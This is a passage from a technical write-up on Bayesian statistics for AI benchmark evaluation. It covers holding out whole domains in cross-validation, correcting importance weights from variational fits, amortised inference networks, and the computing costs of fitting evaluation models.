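Leaving out single answers tests whether a statistical model can predict missing entries in a table. To estimate how an AI system would do in a new domain, the evaluator has to hold out whole domains, and reweighting can then easily fail.

In the eight-domain safety example, the spread between domains is 0.2 in log-odds. With 25 tasks per domain, removing one domain gives a theoretical k of 0.30, which is acceptable. With 400 tasks per domain, k rises to 0.83, which is too high. The additional data make the full posterior for the removed domain's level so narrow that its draws cover only a small part of the range that would be plausible without that domain's data.

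A better method drops the draws of the removed domain's level and keeps only those of the overall level μ. Each draw's weight is one over the probability of the domain's results given μ, where that probability is averaged over the levels the domain might have had. In this example k falls to 0.125, regardless of the number of tasks. k will be higher if the spread between domains is also unknown, since one domain in eight can strongly affect the estimate of the spread. The evaluator can instead refit the model eight times, which takes seconds or minutes for a model this small.

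The same problem arises when the data are counts. If a binomial model stores a benchmark as a single count of correct answers, as in HiBayES, leaving out one observation removes the entire benchmark.

### Reweighting draws from an approximate posterior

When the draws come from a variational or Laplace fit q, the weights must also correct for the difference between q and the posterior. Magnusson and colleagues multiply the two corrections:

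weight = [ 1/p(y_i | θ) ] × [ p(θ | y)/q(θ) ]

Without the second factor, an approximation with half the correct variance would roughly halve the penalty for complexity, and the model would seem to predict better than it does.

They also score only a sample of the answers, choosing them with probability proportional to how badly the full fit predicts them, and then correct for the unequal probabilities. In a regression with 100 correlated coefficients, ten observations chosen this way gave a standard error of 12, compared with 213 for 1,000 observations chosen at random. For the MMLU-Pro table with 4,000 draws, scoring 500 answers instead of all of them would cut the number of likelihood calculations from 2.4 billion to 2.6 million.

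Magnusson and colleagues tested the method on 12,573 measurements of radon gas in homes across 386 US counties. For the simplest of seven models, a Laplace fit with 500 sampled measurements took about 2 seconds, while MCMC with all measurements took 35 seconds. Failures of the reweighting appear in the more complex models. The scores below are expected log predictive densities from all the measurements, so higher is better.

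| What varies by county | k of mean-field fit | Leave-one-out, mean-field | Leave-one-out, MCMC | Ten-fold, mean-field | Ten-fold, MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, partially pooled | 0.28 | −17,090 | −17,085 | −17,090 | −17,102 |
| Intercept | 0.71 | −17,013 | −17,022 | −17,034 | −17,049 |
| Intercept, with uranium levels | 0.89 | −16,957 | −17,136 | −17,035 | −17,050 |
| Intercept and slope | 2.98 | −16,603 | −16,798 | −16,869 | −16,864 |

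Two reweighted mean-field scores were 179 and 195 points higher than the MCMC scores, and k correctly flagged both errors with values well above 0.7. These errors put the uranium model ahead of the plain intercept model, although MCMC put it 114 points behind. But k can be too strict. In a simulated regression with ten correlated coefficients, it flagged every observation, even though the mean-field score was within one point of the MCMC score.

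Variational inference does better in the ten-fold columns. Refitting the mean-field approximation for each fold gave scores within 23 points of ten-fold cross-validation with MCMC for all seven radon models, and ranked the models in the same order. Refitting needs no importance weights, so it depends only on how well each approximation predicts, and mean-field fits tend to predict well. Ten quick variational refits are therefore better than reweighting a single fit for choosing between item response models with thousands of unknowns, where k would almost certainly be too high.

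### Networks that return a posterior in one pass

With amortised inference, which VIBO uses to estimate abilities, refits could take almost no computation if a network returned the whole posterior. A developer trains such a network on simulated data sets whose true parameters are known.

Hierarchical models are difficult for such networks because the number of unknowns changes with the number of groups. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (Habermann, Radev and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that automatically splits the posterior into parts that networks can learn. One network first infers the shared parameters from all the data. A second network then infers each group's parameter from that group's data and the shared parameters. Because the second network is the same for every group, the number of groups can vary without retraining.

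A benchmark table is harder because it is a *crossed* design, in which every answer depends on both an AI system and an item. If the systems' abilities are known, the items' difficulties are independent, so one network can infer each difficulty separately. But the abilities are not independent when the difficulties are unknown, so the network has to infer them one after another. Habermann and colleagues tested their method on a crossed design with medical images and their annotators, and on a survey of British birds with more than 6,500 parameters. In both cases, the posteriors closely matched those from Stan.

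Training the network takes minutes to hours, so it saves time only if the evaluator uses the same statistical model many times. If training took five hours and each fit by sampling took 57 seconds, the weekly schedule of 11 fits would make up the training time after about 29 weeks. With 550 fits a week, it would take less than a week. Checking coverage on thousands of simulated data sets would also become quick. But the evaluator would have to retrain the network after changing the prior or the form of the model, and the network may be wrong for real data that differ from its simulated training data.

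*Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) addresses the need for retraining. Its network takes a description of the prior and the likelihood as input along with the data, so one trained network covers many models. The network returns a normal distribution with correlations, which importance sampling can refine. With this refinement, it was as accurate as much longer NUTS runs.

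Ko and Domke's training objective is also better suited to uncertainty than the ELBO. It minimises the average of KL(p ‖ q), which penalises a q that misses part of the posterior. But they trained the network on models with at most 16 unknowns and 256 observations, and with priors of known width. An item-level model of a benchmark is far too large for these limits. The eight-domain example would fit them if the spread between domains were known, but sampling such a small model takes only seconds anyway.

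### When computation is the bottleneck

HiBayES reports that agent evaluations can cost hundreds of dollars per task. The cost of Bayesian inference is usually negligible by comparison. At $100 a task, one run of GAIA's 165 tasks costs $16,500 for each system. The most expensive version of the weekly schedule, with 550 fits that each take as long as the partial credit model, needs about 250 core-hours, or about $13 at 5 cents per core-hour.

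An inaccurate interval can cost much more. If an approximation understates the standard error by a fifth, achieving the reported precision would take 56% more tasks. For GAIA at $100 a task, that is 93 more tasks, or about $9,300 per system.

Fitting can cost more than collecting the answers when answers are cheap and the table is large. If a multiple-choice answer costs a tenth of a cent, running a new model on all of MMLU-Pro costs about $12, while eleven fits that each use four cores for 10 hours 43 minutes cost about $24. But the wait is likely to matter more than the money, particularly if a developer wants same-day results for every new version of a model.

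Simulation studies need even more computation. Checking coverage with 1,000 simulated data sets would take 16 hours at 57 seconds per fit, but 40 days at 57 minutes per fit. The slower fits would take less than ten hours if they were split across 100 machines.
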